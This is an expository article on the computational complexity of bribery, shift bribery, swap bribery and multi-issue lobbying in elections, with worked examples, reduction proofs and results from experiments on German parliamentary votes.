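# Multi-issue and shift bribery in committee elections: how an outsider pays to change individual votes

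## Committee elections and the briber's problem

In voting theory, bribery is a model in which an outside agent pays voters to change their ballots and looks for the cheapest set of payments that brings about a chosen result. It belongs to computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics that studies, for example, how hard it is to compute who has won an election or how to make someone else win. The subject began when Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, asked whether a briber can make a given candidate win by changing at most a given number of votes. Later researchers let the briber buy smaller changes. In shift bribery, the briber pays voters to move one preferred candidate up their rankings without changing the order of the others. In multi-issue bribery, voters decide several questions, and the briber pays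 them to change their answers to some of them.

The model can describe literal bribery, but it can also describe a lawful campaign. Faliszewski and colleagues wrote that they implied no moral failure on the part of the voters: "Bribes are simply payments." In a campaign, a candidate has a limited sum for meetings, leaflets and advertisements, some voters cost more to persuade than others, and the campaign manager wants to know how to spend the money most effectively. *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a product manager preparing a demonstration for senior managers, who are choosing which of the company's products to keep selling.

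When the calculation is difficult, it matters whether the payments are seen as an attack on the election or as honest campaigning. If they are an attack, a problem too hard to solve protects the voters, and Faliszewski and Rothe (2016), in *Control and Bribery in Voting*, call such protections "complexity shields". For an honest campaign, the same difficulty is an obstacle and a fast algorithm is welcome. The calculation is also useful after the vote. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Tamper with a Parliament* that an audit may be reasonable if changing a handful of ballots would have given a party one more seat.

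### What a committee election is for

A committee election fills a fixed number of seats, k, from a longer list of candidates. The "committee" may be a parliament, the shortlist for a prize, or the products that an online shop puts on its front page. *Multiwinner Voting* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) sorts such elections by purpose. A jury drawing up a shortlist wants the best candidates judged individually, so two very similar candidates should normally both get in or both stay out. A city placing fire stations wants variety, so it would not put every station in the centre, even if that were the best site for a single station. A parliament should reflect the voters' views in proportion to their numbers.

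These aims conflict, so there is no single standard committee rule (a voting rule that elects k candidates together). The choice of rule also determines what the briber has to buy. If voters' points go to candidates separately, the preferred candidate, p, needs only to overtake enough rivals, but if the rule scores whole committees, p's chances depend on the other members.

### Rankings, points and four rules

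Each voter submits a preference order, a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst without ties. Most of the rules below turn these rankings into points using either the Borda score or the t-Approval score. With m candidates, the Borda score gives m − 1 points to a voter's first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The t-Approval score gives one point to each of the voter's top t candidates and none to the rest. A candidate's total is the sum of their points from all voters.

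Under the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), the k candidates with the most first places, and so the highest 1-Approval scores, win. Under Bloc, the k candidates with the highest k-Approval scores win, so each voter in effect names a full committee. Under k-Borda, the k candidates with the highest Borda scores win. *Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) gives the example of the Eurovision Song Contest, which chooses its finalists with a system very close to k-Borda.

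Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each voter's representative is the committee member that voter ranks highest. A committee's score is the sum of the points that voters give to their own representatives, and the committee with the highest score wins. Chamberlin and Courant (1983) devised the rule in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* as a variant of the Borda rule that would select a maximally representative body. Some versions use t-Approval points, but "Chamberlin–Courant" here means the Borda version unless stated otherwise.

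### Five voters, four candidates, two seats

For example, five voters rank the candidates a, b, c and p to fill two seats, and the briber wants p to win one of them.

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a | b | p | c |
| v2 | a | c | b | p |
| v3 | b | a | c | p |
| v4 | c | b | p | a |
| v5 | p | c | a | b |

With four candidates a first place is worth 3 Borda points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. Candidate a therefore collects 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 9. The totals are:

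| Candidate | First places (SNTV) | Top-two places (Bloc) | Borda points (k-Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Under SNTV, a wins a seat and b, c and p tie for the second, so the winning committees are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, p}. Under Bloc, a, b and c tie with three points each, so any two of them form a winning committee. Under k-Borda, a finishes first and b and c tie for second, so the winning committees are {a, b} and {a, c}.

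Chamberlin–Courant requires scoring all six possible pairs. The pair {a, c} scores 13, because a represents v1, v2 and v3 for 3 + 3 + 2 points and c represents v4 and v5 for 3 + 2. The pairs {a, b}, {a, p} and {b, c} have 12 points each, {b, p} has 11 and {c, p} has 10, so {a, c} wins alone. (With 2-Approval points, {b, c} would tie with it, since each pair contains a top-two choice of every voter.) Although p is last by three Borda points, {a, p} scores only one point less than {a, c}, because p is the first choice of v5, whom a represents poorly.

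When several committees tie for the win, Bredereck and colleagues count the briber as successful if p belongs to at least one of them. By that standard p has already won under SNTV, and the briber need not pay anybody. A stricter standard requires p to belong to every winning committee, which the SNTV result does not satisfy. They report that all the results in their 2016 paper also hold under the stricter standard, after small adjustments to the proofs, so the choice affects the price in a particular election more than it affects the theory.

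### The cheapest successful bribe

Every problem in this literature has roughly the same form. Let n be the number of voters, let w₁, …, wₙ stand for the votes after the payments, and let πᵢ(wᵢ) be what voter i charges for casting wᵢ in place of the original vote. Keeping the original vote costs nothing. A vote that no money could buy has an infinite price. The briber's problem is then to

minimise π₁(w₁) + π₂(w₂) + … + πₙ(wₙ)

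subject to the condition that the votes w₁, …, wₙ produce the wanted result under the rule in force.

Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, use a price function of this sort to describe several kinds of bribery in one framework. The kinds differ mostly in their prices. If a voter charges one flat fee for any new ranking, the briber is buying whole votes. If only changes that move p upwards have a finite price, the problem is shift bribery. The framework also covers multi-issue voting, where each wᵢ is a list of yes/no answers and the wanted result is a list of decisions.

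*Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (Elkind and Faliszewski, 2010) gives a shorter notation for shift bribery. The briber picks a shift action (s₁, …, sₙ), where sᵢ is the number of places that p moves up in voter i's ranking, and pays π₁(s₁) + … + πₙ(sₙ). Each voter's price function is zero for no movement and never falls as p moves further. In a committee election, the bribery succeeds if p belongs to a winning committee after the shifts.

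In the five-voter election, voter v5 already ranks p first. The briber can move p up by 0 to 2 places in the votes of v1 and v4, and by 0 to 3 places in those of v2 and v3. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 shift actions, few enough to price each one and recount the votes by hand. Later sections work out the cheapest one that makes p win.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems require, deals mainly in yes/no questions, so researchers add a budget B to the input and ask whether some successful bribe costs at most B. Anyone who knows the minimum cost can answer this question by comparing it with B. Conversely, repeated budget questions can find the minimum. Suppose prices are whole numbers and buying every possible shift would cost 1,000. We can ask whether 1,000 is enough, then 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer. Each answer after the first halves the remaining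 range, so about ten questions find the minimum. A fast method for the budget question therefore gives a fast method for finding the minimum, and a proof that the budget question is hard applies to both.

### What "hard" means

A problem counts as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Finding the winners under SNTV, Bloc or k-Borda is easy because it takes only adding and sorting.

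NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. The budget question under k-Borda is in NP because, given a shift action, one can quickly add up the prices and recount the votes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists. To prove that a bribery problem is NP-hard, one usually reduces a known NP-hard problem to it by building an election in which a bribe within the budget exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. A fast algorithm for finding bribes would then solve the original problem too.

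Shift bribery for a single winner is NP-hard under the Borda rule, even when every voter charges 1 per place (unit prices), but easy under t-Approval. Borda is hard partly because voters are indivisible. Koutecký and colleagues replaced the separate voters with a continuous mass and let the briber move any fraction of it, which made Borda shift bribery solvable in polynomial time.

In Chamberlin–Courant elections, finding the winning committee is NP-hard even without bribery. Four candidates and two seats give only six committees to score, but 100 candidates and 10 seats give more than 17 trillion. A briber may therefore be unable to tell whether a proposed bribe works.

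NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, though, so a hardness proof is weaker protection against a real briber than the word "shield" suggests. The problem may still be manageable in the elections people actually hold. Faliszewski and colleagues mention researchers who routinely compute the results of several NP-hard committee rules with 200 candidates and 200 voters.

When the cheapest bribe is hard to compute, the briber can accept one that may cost more. An algorithm has approximation factor 2 if its bribe always works and never costs more than twice the minimum. Elkind and Faliszewski found a polynomial-time algorithm with this factor for shift bribery under every single-winner rule that awards points by position. If it returns a bribe costing 80, the minimum is between 40 and 80, so a budget of 100 is enough, a budget of 30 is not, and a budget of 60 may or may not be. Some problems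 have an approximation scheme, a family of algorithms with factors as close to 1 as desired, though factors closer to 1 require longer running times.

Another approach is to ask which feature of the election makes the problem hard. Researchers pick one quantity, the parameter, such as the number of voters n, and study how the running time depends on it separately from everything else. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for n if some algorithm solves it in time f(n) × (size of the input)ᶜ, where f may be any computable function, however fast it grows, and c is a constant that does not depend on n. The running time can then grow steeply only in n, so when n is small the problem is manageable even with a great many candidates.

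Trying every shift action does not meet this standard. With m candidates and n voters, there are up to m choices of shift for each voter and so up to mⁿ shift actions, which puts the number of voters in the exponent of m. For ten voters and 100 candidates, that is 10²⁰ possibilities, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ × m² steps would take about ten million steps for the same election. Doubling the number of candidates multiplies the number of shift actions by 1,024, but the number of steps in the second algorithm by only 4. Problems for which the exponent may grow with the parameter, as it does in mⁿ, form a larger class called XP.

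The classes W[1], W[2] and so on lie between FPT and XP, each containing the one before. They play roughly the same role for fixed-parameter tractability that NP plays for polynomial time. A standard W[1]-hard problem is to find h people in a network of acquaintances who all know one another, with h as the parameter. A standard W[2]-hard problem is to choose h sets from a given collection that together cover every element. Researchers widely believe that neither has an FPT algorithm. To show that a bribery problem is W[1]-hard for the number of voters, one translates a problem such as the acquaintance problem into an election. Unlike in an ordinary reduction, the number of voters may depend only on h, however large the network is, though the number of candidates can grow with the network.

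Bredereck and colleagues gave a proof of this kind for shift bribery under the Borda rule with unit prices. "Hard with few voters" means that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of voters, by trying all mⁿ shift actions, but that almost certainly no algorithm has an exponent that stays fixed as the number of voters grows. This matters in practice when a small panel ranks many options, as when a search tool combines the rankings of a few search engines, with the engines as voters and the web pages as candidates. National elections usually have millions of voters and few candidates, and the same Borda problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates.

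## 2006 to 2009: from buying a whole vote to paying for each place in a ranking

In the earliest bribery problems, the briber pays a voter once and may then rewrite the whole ballot. Faliszewski and colleagues studied four versions. In the basic version every voter costs the same, so the briber wants to change as few votes as possible. In the priced version each voter sets their own price. In the weighted version some ballots count for more than others, as they do when shareholders vote, but the briber still wants to change as few ballots as possible. The last version has both prices and weights. In all four, the briber wants candidate p to win a single seat.

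### Buying whole votes

Under plurality, as under SNTV with one seat, the candidate with the most first places wins. The basic version is easy to solve. The briber pays a voter of any current leader to put p first, and repeats this until p wins. Suppose a has 10 first places, b has 9 and p has 3. Five purchases, each from whoever leads at the time, leave a and b with 7 each and p with 8. Four would not be enough, because p would have 7 and a and b would share 15, so one of them would have at least 8.

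This greedy method never buys more votes than necessary. Each purchase gives p one vote, whoever sells it, so the only choice is which candidate loses one. If a successful bribe takes no votes from the leaders, then p's gains alone are enough to catch them, and buying the same number of votes from the leaders' supporters would also have worked.

When voters charge different prices, the greedy method may not find the cheapest bribe. If a has four voters who charge 10 each, b has three who charge 1 each, and p has one voter, the method first buys one of a's voters for 10. Buying all three of b's voters costs 3 and brings p level with a. Faliszewski and colleagues solve this by trying each possible final total r for p, of which there are at most n + 1. For each rival with more than r votes, the briber buys that rival's cheapest voters until only r are left. If p still has fewer than r votes,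 the briber buys the cheapest remaining voters, whoever they support. The answer is the cheapest successful bribe across all values of r.

The same idea works when voters have weights but no prices, except that the briber picks the heaviest voters instead of the cheapest. Because r can be very large, trying every value would take too long, but it is enough to try the totals a rival could have left after losing some number of their heaviest voters.

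When voters have both prices and weights, the problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), even with only two candidates. The proof starts from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers add up to 2S. The election has one voter for each number, and that number is both the voter's weight and the voter's price. Every voter prefers the rival c to p, and the budget is S. To tie, p needs votes with a total weight of at least S. Each unit of weight costs 1, so the briber can buy a weight of at most S. A successful bribe must therefore buy voters whose numbers add up to exactly S, and the remaining voters form the other half of the split.

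The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 22, and a budget of 11 is enough because 5 + 6 = 11. If the 8 becomes a 10, the total rises to 24, but no group adds up to 12. With a budget of 12, the briber can buy a weight of at most 11, which loses to the remaining 13. The cheapest successful bribe now costs 13.

Faliszewski and colleagues also considered veto, under which the candidate with the fewest last places wins, and approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. The results vary a good deal:

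| What the voters have | Plurality | Veto | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prices nor weights | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Prices only | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Weights only | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Prices and weights | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

These results allow any number of candidates. When that number is fixed and voters have prices but no weights, the bribery problem can be solved in polynomial time under every rule that gives points by position. Two voters with the same ranking differ only in price, so the briber needs to decide how many voters to buy from each ranking and how many to move to each ranking. A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, and the proof's bound on the number of combinations to check is n⁴⁸ for n voters.

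Bribery under approval voting is hard even when all voters are alike. The proof uses another standard problem, exact cover by 3-sets. Given 3h elements and q three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether some h of the sets contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes a candidate, and each set becomes a voter who approves exactly its three members. Further voters with a single approval each bring every element up to q + 1 approvals and p up to q − h. The briber may buy h voters, which raises p to at most q approvals, so p can win only if each of the 3h elements loses an approval. The h voters can remove that many only if each removes three different ones, so the bought voters correspond to an exact cover.

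The problem is hard because the briber buys approvals in bundles. One payment removes all three of a voter's approvals, so the briber must choose voters whose bundles fit together. Faliszewski and colleagues found that the problem becomes easy if the briber instead pays separately for each approval added or withdrawn. The briber guesses p's final total, buys the cheapest new approvals for p, and then buys the cheapest withdrawals from each rival who is still ahead. This method works with either prices or weights, but the problem with both is again NP-complete when the numbers can be large.

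### Prices that depend on the change

A single price for any change is also unrealistic. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) describes a voter who ranks a, b, c and d in that order, would be content with a or b, and strongly dislikes c and d. This voter might put b first for a small sum but would not put c first for any amount.

Prices of this kind can also reflect the briber's own restrictions. Faliszewski and colleagues had already studied "negative" bribery, in which the briber may not buy votes for p, because many bought votes for p might give the scheme away. The briber instead moves votes from the leaders to weaker rivals. The nonuniform model can represent this restriction without a special rule by setting the price of bribing a voter to vote for p above the budget.

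In Faliszewski's model each voter has a number of points to distribute, and a price for moving one point from any candidate to any other. The model covers plurality, where each voter has one point, as well as veto, approval voting and t-Approval. The algorithm again tries each possible final score r for p, and for each r it routes the points through a network. Each point starts at the candidate who holds it, stays there or moves to another candidate at the voter's price for that change, and then goes to the receiving candidate's tally, which can take at most r points. A large surcharge on every point that ends with a rival ensures that the cheapest routing gives p as many points as possible. A standard algorithm finds this routing in polynomial time.

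Varying prices alone do not make bribery hard. With weighted voters, however, the problem is NP-complete even when each voter has one point to give, because weighted negative bribery is a special case and is already NP-complete.

However, the model did not cover rankings. Moving one candidate up a ranking pushes others down, and under Borda that changes several scores at once. Faliszewski wrote that the pricing schemes for rankings found so far were "neither as convincing nor as elegant".

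### Paying for swaps

In 2009, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko proposed a workable scheme in *Swap Bribery*, in which the briber pays for each swap of two candidates next to each other in a voter's ranking. Ten candidates can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, far too many for a voter to price one by one. Pricing each ordered pair of candidates takes only 90 numbers, and a sequence of neighbouring swaps can turn any ranking into any other.

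The lowest price for turning one ranking into another is easy to compute, because it is the sum of the prices of the pairs whose order differs between the two. The briber has to swap each of these pairs at least once. For example, changing a, b, c into c, b, a reverses three pairs, so it takes at least three swaps. One swap per pair is enough, because as long as some pairs are in the wrong order, at least one of them is a pair of neighbours, and swapping two neighbours doesn't change the order of any other pair.

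Choosing which rankings to aim for is harder. Swap bribery can be solved in polynomial time under plurality and under veto (which is t-Approval with t always one less than the number of candidates). Under t-Approval with any fixed t of 2 or more, and no limit on the number of candidates, it is NP-complete. It is also NP-complete for a single voter if t can grow with the number of candidates. One difficulty is that the briber may save money by moving candidates other than p. Suppose a voter ranks u, w, p, and the briber wants p in the top two. Moving p past w costs 1, while moving p past u is free, and so is swapping u and w. The briber can therefore avoid paying by swapping u and w first and then moving p past u. With many rivals, the number of possible detours like this becomes very large.

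Elkind and colleagues also connected swap bribery with an existing problem, which asks whether rankings can be completed so that p wins when voters have ranked only some pairs of candidates. They completed the rankings in any consistent way, set the price of reversing a pair to 1 if the voter had ranked it and 0 otherwise, and set the budget to zero. The rankings that can be reached for free are then exactly the possible completions. The completion problem was already known to be NP-complete under Borda, so swap bribery under Borda is NP-hard too.

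### Shift bribery

Shift bribery is the special case of swap bribery in which every swap moves p up. Elkind and colleagues argued for this restriction on the grounds that spending campaign money to promote another candidate may look unethical. The restriction also rules out the detours just described.

As before, πᵢ(s) is what voter i charges for moving p up by s places, where πᵢ(0) = 0 and πᵢ(s) never falls as s grows. If p is in place j of the voter's ranking, then πᵢ(s) = ∞ for s ≥ j, since only j − 1 candidates are above p. Given an election, the price functions and a budget B, the question is whether some shift action (s₁, …, sₙ) with π₁(s₁) + … + πₙ(sₙ) ≤ B makes p win. This becomes a swap bribery problem if each swap that moves p up costs the extra price of one more place and all other swaps have infinite prices. For example, if a voter charges 2, 3 and 7 for moving p up by one, two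 and three places, p's three successive swaps cost 2, 1 and 4.

Under t-Approval the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Paying a voter who already has p in the top t places gains nothing. For any other voter, the only sensible purchase is to move p to exactly place t, since moving p higher costs no less and earns no more points. This gives p one point and takes one from the candidate who was in place t. The problem is then the same as bribery under plurality with priced voters, where each of these voters counts as a supporter of the candidate in place t. The method of guessing p's final total then finds the cheapest bribe.

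In the five-voter election, suppose there is one seat, the rule is 2-Approval and prices are unit prices. Candidates a, b and c have three points each and p has one. To bring p up to three points, the briber must pay two voters. Voters v1 and v4 have p in third place and charge 1 each to move p to second, while v2 and v3 have p last and charge 2 each. Paying v1 and v4 costs 2 in total and leaves a, c and p tied on three points.

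Under Borda, p gains a point for each place it climbs and the candidate it passes loses one, so a long move affects several rivals. In the same election a has 9 points, b and c have 8, and p has 5. Moving p up two places in all would give it 7 points. To tie for first, it would then need a to lose two points and b and c one each, which makes four, but two places take away only two. Moving p up three places gives it 8 points, and then only a has to lose a point. In v1's ranking p has to pass b before it can pass a. The briber moves p to the top of that ranking and past b in v4's, for a total of 3, and a, c and p tie on 8.

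With many voters, the briber must fit together bundles of rivals for the preferred candidate p to pass, choosing which rivals and how often. Elkind and colleagues proved that shift bribery under Borda is NP-complete, again by reducing from exact cover by 3-sets, here with 3h elements and q sets. The candidates are the 3h elements and p.

1. For each set, one voter ranks its three members first, then p, then everyone else. This voter charges 1 for moving p up, whether by one, two or three places.
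2. For each of these voters, a second voter has exactly the reverse ranking. The two together give every candidate 3h points, so these 2q voters leave all candidates tied.
3. Two more voters rank p last and the elements in opposite orders. Between them they give each element 3h + 1 points and p none.
4. The voters in steps 2 and 3 charge h + 1 for any move, and the budget is h, so the briber cannot buy them.

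Every element therefore starts 3h + 1 points ahead of p. The briber can buy at most h voters, and each one moves p up by at most three places, so p gains at most 3h points. An element stays ahead of p unless it also loses a point. There are 3h elements, and the purchases together take away at most 3h points, so each element must lose exactly one for p to catch up with all of them. This happens exactly when the h purchased voters correspond to sets that cover every element once.

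With six elements, for example, h is 2 and each element starts 7 points ahead of p. If the collection contains {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, buying the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} gives p six points and takes one from each element, so p ties with every element. Buying the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} also gives p six points, but it takes two from element 1 and none from element 6, which stays one point ahead of p.

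The proof works because the briber must buy each voter's three passes together and cannot buy part of a voter. The difficulty therefore disappears in the continuous model of Koutecký and colleagues. Approximation algorithms are another way to avoid it.

### Hardness as protection

Researchers had reasons to welcome results like these. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) started from theorems that every voting rule meeting a few mild conditions sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. They proposed that such a rule "might not be manipulable in practice" if working out which false ballot to cast takes too long.

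They showed that a simple procedure finds the ballot under plurality and Borda. It puts the favourite first, fills each next place with any candidate who can take it without beating the favourite, and reports failure if nobody can. But the same task is NP-complete under a rule that ranks candidates by the number of rivals they beat head to head and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the rivals each tied candidate has beaten. Chess federations use tie-breaks of this kind. The simple procedure no longer works under this rule because placing a rival low on the ballot can change other candidates' tie-break scores.

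The briber in these models knows every vote and every price, which no real briber does. This strengthens hardness results in one respect, because an attack that is hard to compute with complete information must also be hard in more realistic settings. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) make this argument about manipulation in *AI's War on Manipulation*, and it extends naturally to bribery.

The worst-case objection still applies, because the hard elections may be ones that nobody would ever hold. Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate it with Partition, which is NP-complete but easy to solve in most practical settings. Their example bears directly on plurality with prices and weights, because that problem was proved hard by translating Partition into it. In an election with two candidates and 1,000 voters, a briber with a budget of 500,000 cannot try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups of voters. The briber can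 instead go through the voters one at a time and record, for each sum up to the budget, the greatest weight that sum can buy. That takes about 500 million simple steps, which an ordinary computer does in seconds.

Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this approach works for any number of candidates if either the prices or the weights are small numbers. They added that voters set their own prices and may well keep them low. In a shareholder vote, the weights can run into the millions, but the problem is still easy if every voter charges a small whole number of thousands of dollars.

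The Borda proof is open to a similar doubt. Its elections consist almost entirely of pairs of voters with exactly opposite rankings, and the briber can bribe only one voter in each pair. Actual electorates are unlikely to look like that, so the proof does not settle whether actual Borda elections are easy or hard to bribe.

Evidence that typical elections are easy to attack was also thin in 2009. Some readers had concluded from a much-discussed paper by Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, that manipulation works most of the time. Faliszewski and colleagues pointed out that for a single manipulating voter the paper guarantees only a frequency on the order of 1/n², where n is the number of voters. With 1,000 voters, that is on the order of one election in a million.

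They did not claim that their hardness results protect real elections. They listed among their paper's contributions concrete examples of problems that are NP-complete in general but easy in the most natural cases. Elkind and colleagues likewise described finding NP-hard cases as "a useful first step" towards a voting rule that truly resists dishonest behaviour.

Some later proofs show that the worst case is considerably harder than was first known. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) deals with the original problem, changing as few whole votes as possible, under the single transferable vote with one winner. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes on to each voter's next choice. Buying all n votes uses at most n times the minimum number. The paper proves that guaranteeing a solution within a factor of n¹⁻ᶻ of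 the minimum is NP-hard for any constant z above zero, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee little better than buying every vote. An earlier result had ruled out only factors below 2. The new proof also concerns specially constructed elections and does not show how often a real one would be hard to bribe.

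## 2007 to 2016: paying voters to change their votes on several issues

In the problems described so far, voters choose among candidates. But the same people often vote on multiple questions, as when a state holds several referendums on one day or a parliament works through its agenda. In 2007, Christian, Fellows and colleagues asked in *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* how a lobby with limited means could get its way on all the questions at once. They asked because a critic of American politics had argued that interest groups were too entrenched in Washington for government to work properly, and had recommended referendums as a remedy. Referendums would be a remedy only if lobbies could not capture them too.

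### The lobbying problem

Christian and colleagues write the votes as a table with one row for each voter and one column for each issue. An entry is 1 if the voter intends to vote yes and 0 if no. The lobby knows the whole table and wants a particular result on each issue. It can win over k voters, who then vote as it likes on every issue. The lobbying problem is to decide whether the lobby can get the majority it wants in every column by rewriting k rows.

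Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, simplify the table by letting a 1 mean that the voter agrees with the lobby and leaving out the issues that the lobby is already winning. Each remaining issue has a gap, which is the number of extra votes it needs for a majority. Buying a group of voters works if, on every remaining issue, the number of voters in the group who oppose the lobby is at least as large as the gap.

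Their example comes from recorded votes in the German parliament in 2013. Five faction leaders voted on whether access to water is a human right, whether to ban the nationalist party, and whether to give financial help to Ireland and to Cyprus. An imaginary lobby wants yes on the first two and no on the others. Three leaders already support the ban, which leaves three issues:

| Leader | Water | Ireland | Cyprus |
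|---|---|---|---|
| Brüderle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gysi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kauder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Künast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steinmeier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lobby is two votes short on both Ireland and Cyprus, so it must buy at least two voters. Any two leaders except Gysi are enough, because the other four all oppose the lobby on Ireland and Cyprus, and only Künast already agrees with it on water. If the lobby could pay for single votes instead, it would need five changes, one on water and two each on Ireland and Cyprus. Buying Brüderle and Kauder changes six votes.

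### Payment per vote and payment per voter

The lobby's problem is easy to solve when each voter charges a separate price for changing their vote on each issue. A payment on one issue then affects neither the result nor the prices on any other, so the lobby can treat each issue as a separate election. For each one, it sorts its opponents by price and buys the cheapest votes until it has enough to win. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (Binkele-Raible, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2011) uses this argument to show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

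When the lobby pays per voter, it has to find bundles of votes that fit together, as a briber does under approval voting. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with six voters and five issues:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
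| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A majority is four votes, so issue 1 lacks two votes and each of the others lacks one. Buying voters 2 and 3 gives the lobby a majority on every issue. If the lobby buys voter 1 first, it has to buy three voters in total, because issues 1, 4 and 5 each still lack a vote and none of the remaining voters opposes the lobby on all three. This happens even though voter 1 looks just as useful at the start, adding a vote on issue 1 and on two other issues.

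In a variant between the two kinds of payment, the lobby can change only a limited number of each voter's votes. In an earlier version of their paper, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2012) showed that this problem is easy if the limit is one vote and NP-hard for any fixed limit of four or more. They left limits of two and three open.

### Why a small number of purchases does not help

Christian and colleagues chose k, the number of voters the lobby buys, as their parameter because a lobby can realistically influence only a few people. They proved that the lobbying problem is W[2]-complete for k, meaning it is W[2]-hard and belongs to W[2].

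The hardness proof starts from the dominating set problem, which is W[2]-complete. The problem is to decide whether a network of q points contains k points such that every other point is next to at least one of them. The proof turns the network into a vote.

1. Each point becomes a voter. A further q − 2k + 1 "filler" voters bring the total to 2q − 2k + 1, so a majority is q − k + 1.
2. On one control issue, all the point voters oppose the lobby and all the fillers agree with it. The lobby is k votes short on this issue.
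3. Each point also becomes an issue. The voter for that point and the voters for its neighbours oppose the lobby, and the other point voters agree with it. The fillers' votes are set so that the lobby is exactly one vote short.

The lobby can buy k voters and needs k votes on the control issue, so it must buy k point voters. To win the issue for a given point, it must buy the voter for that point or for one of its neighbours. The lobby therefore succeeds exactly when the points whose voters it buys form a dominating set.

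For example, with five points in a ring and k = 2, the construction has seven voters and six issues, and a majority is four votes. Buying the voters for points 1 and 3 wins all six issues, because every other point is next to point 1 or point 3. Buying the voters for points 1 and 2 leaves the issue for point 4 one vote short.

To show that the problem belongs to W[2], Christian and colleagues translate it into a version of the dominating set problem in which no two chosen points may be neighbours. Their network has a point for each combination of one of the k purchases and a voter. Links between these points ensure that each purchase picks one voter and that no voter is picked twice. For an issue with gap g, the network has one further point for every group of k − g + 1 purchases, linked to the points where one of those purchases buys an opponent. These further points ensure that every such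 group includes an opponent, which is possible only if at least g of the k purchases are of opponents.

The best general method known for W[2]-complete problems is to try every group of k. A parliament of 620 members has more than 2 × 10²¹ possible groups of ten.

### Is lobbying "virtually impossible"?

Christian and colleagues concluded that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible", even for a lobby that knows every voter's preferences. They hoped that computational difficulty could protect votes as it protects encrypted messages. But here too, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in practice. Their own remark that the number of alternatives in a vote seldom exceeds 20 partly supports this objection.

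Bredereck and colleagues showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of issues, m. Two voters who give the same answers are interchangeable, and there are at most 2ᵐ different sets of answers. The lobby therefore only has to decide how many voters of each type to buy. If cᵢ is the number of voters of type i and bᵢ the number that the lobby buys, the task is to

minimise b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …

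subject to 0 ≤ bᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every type, and to the condition that for each issue, the purchases from types that oppose the lobby on it add up to at least its gap. This is an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. The guaranteed running time is useless in practice. For five issues it is already more than 10¹²⁰ steps. Commercial solvers usually do far better than such guarantees, so Bredereck and colleagues tested one.

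The experiments used 67 issues from the recorded votes of the German parliament in 2012 and 2013, with 620 members voting. Each of the 2,400 test cases contained 5 to 60 of these issues, and the lobby's assumed goal was to overturn the majority on all of them. The solver found the cheapest solution to every case in less than 0.07 seconds. Members of the same party tend to vote alike, so the solver had at most 103 types of voter to consider.

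They also tried a greedy method, which repeatedly buys the voter who opposes the lobby on the most issues with the largest gap, breaking ties by the issues with smaller gaps. It bought the fewest possible voters in all the parliamentary cases. They proved that it always does so with up to four issues, and that with m > 4 issues it buys at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ times as many voters as the largest gap. On random data with up to about 300 issues and 1,000 voters, it bought on average less than one voter more than the minimum. The exact solver finished more than 95 per cent of the random cases within five minutes.

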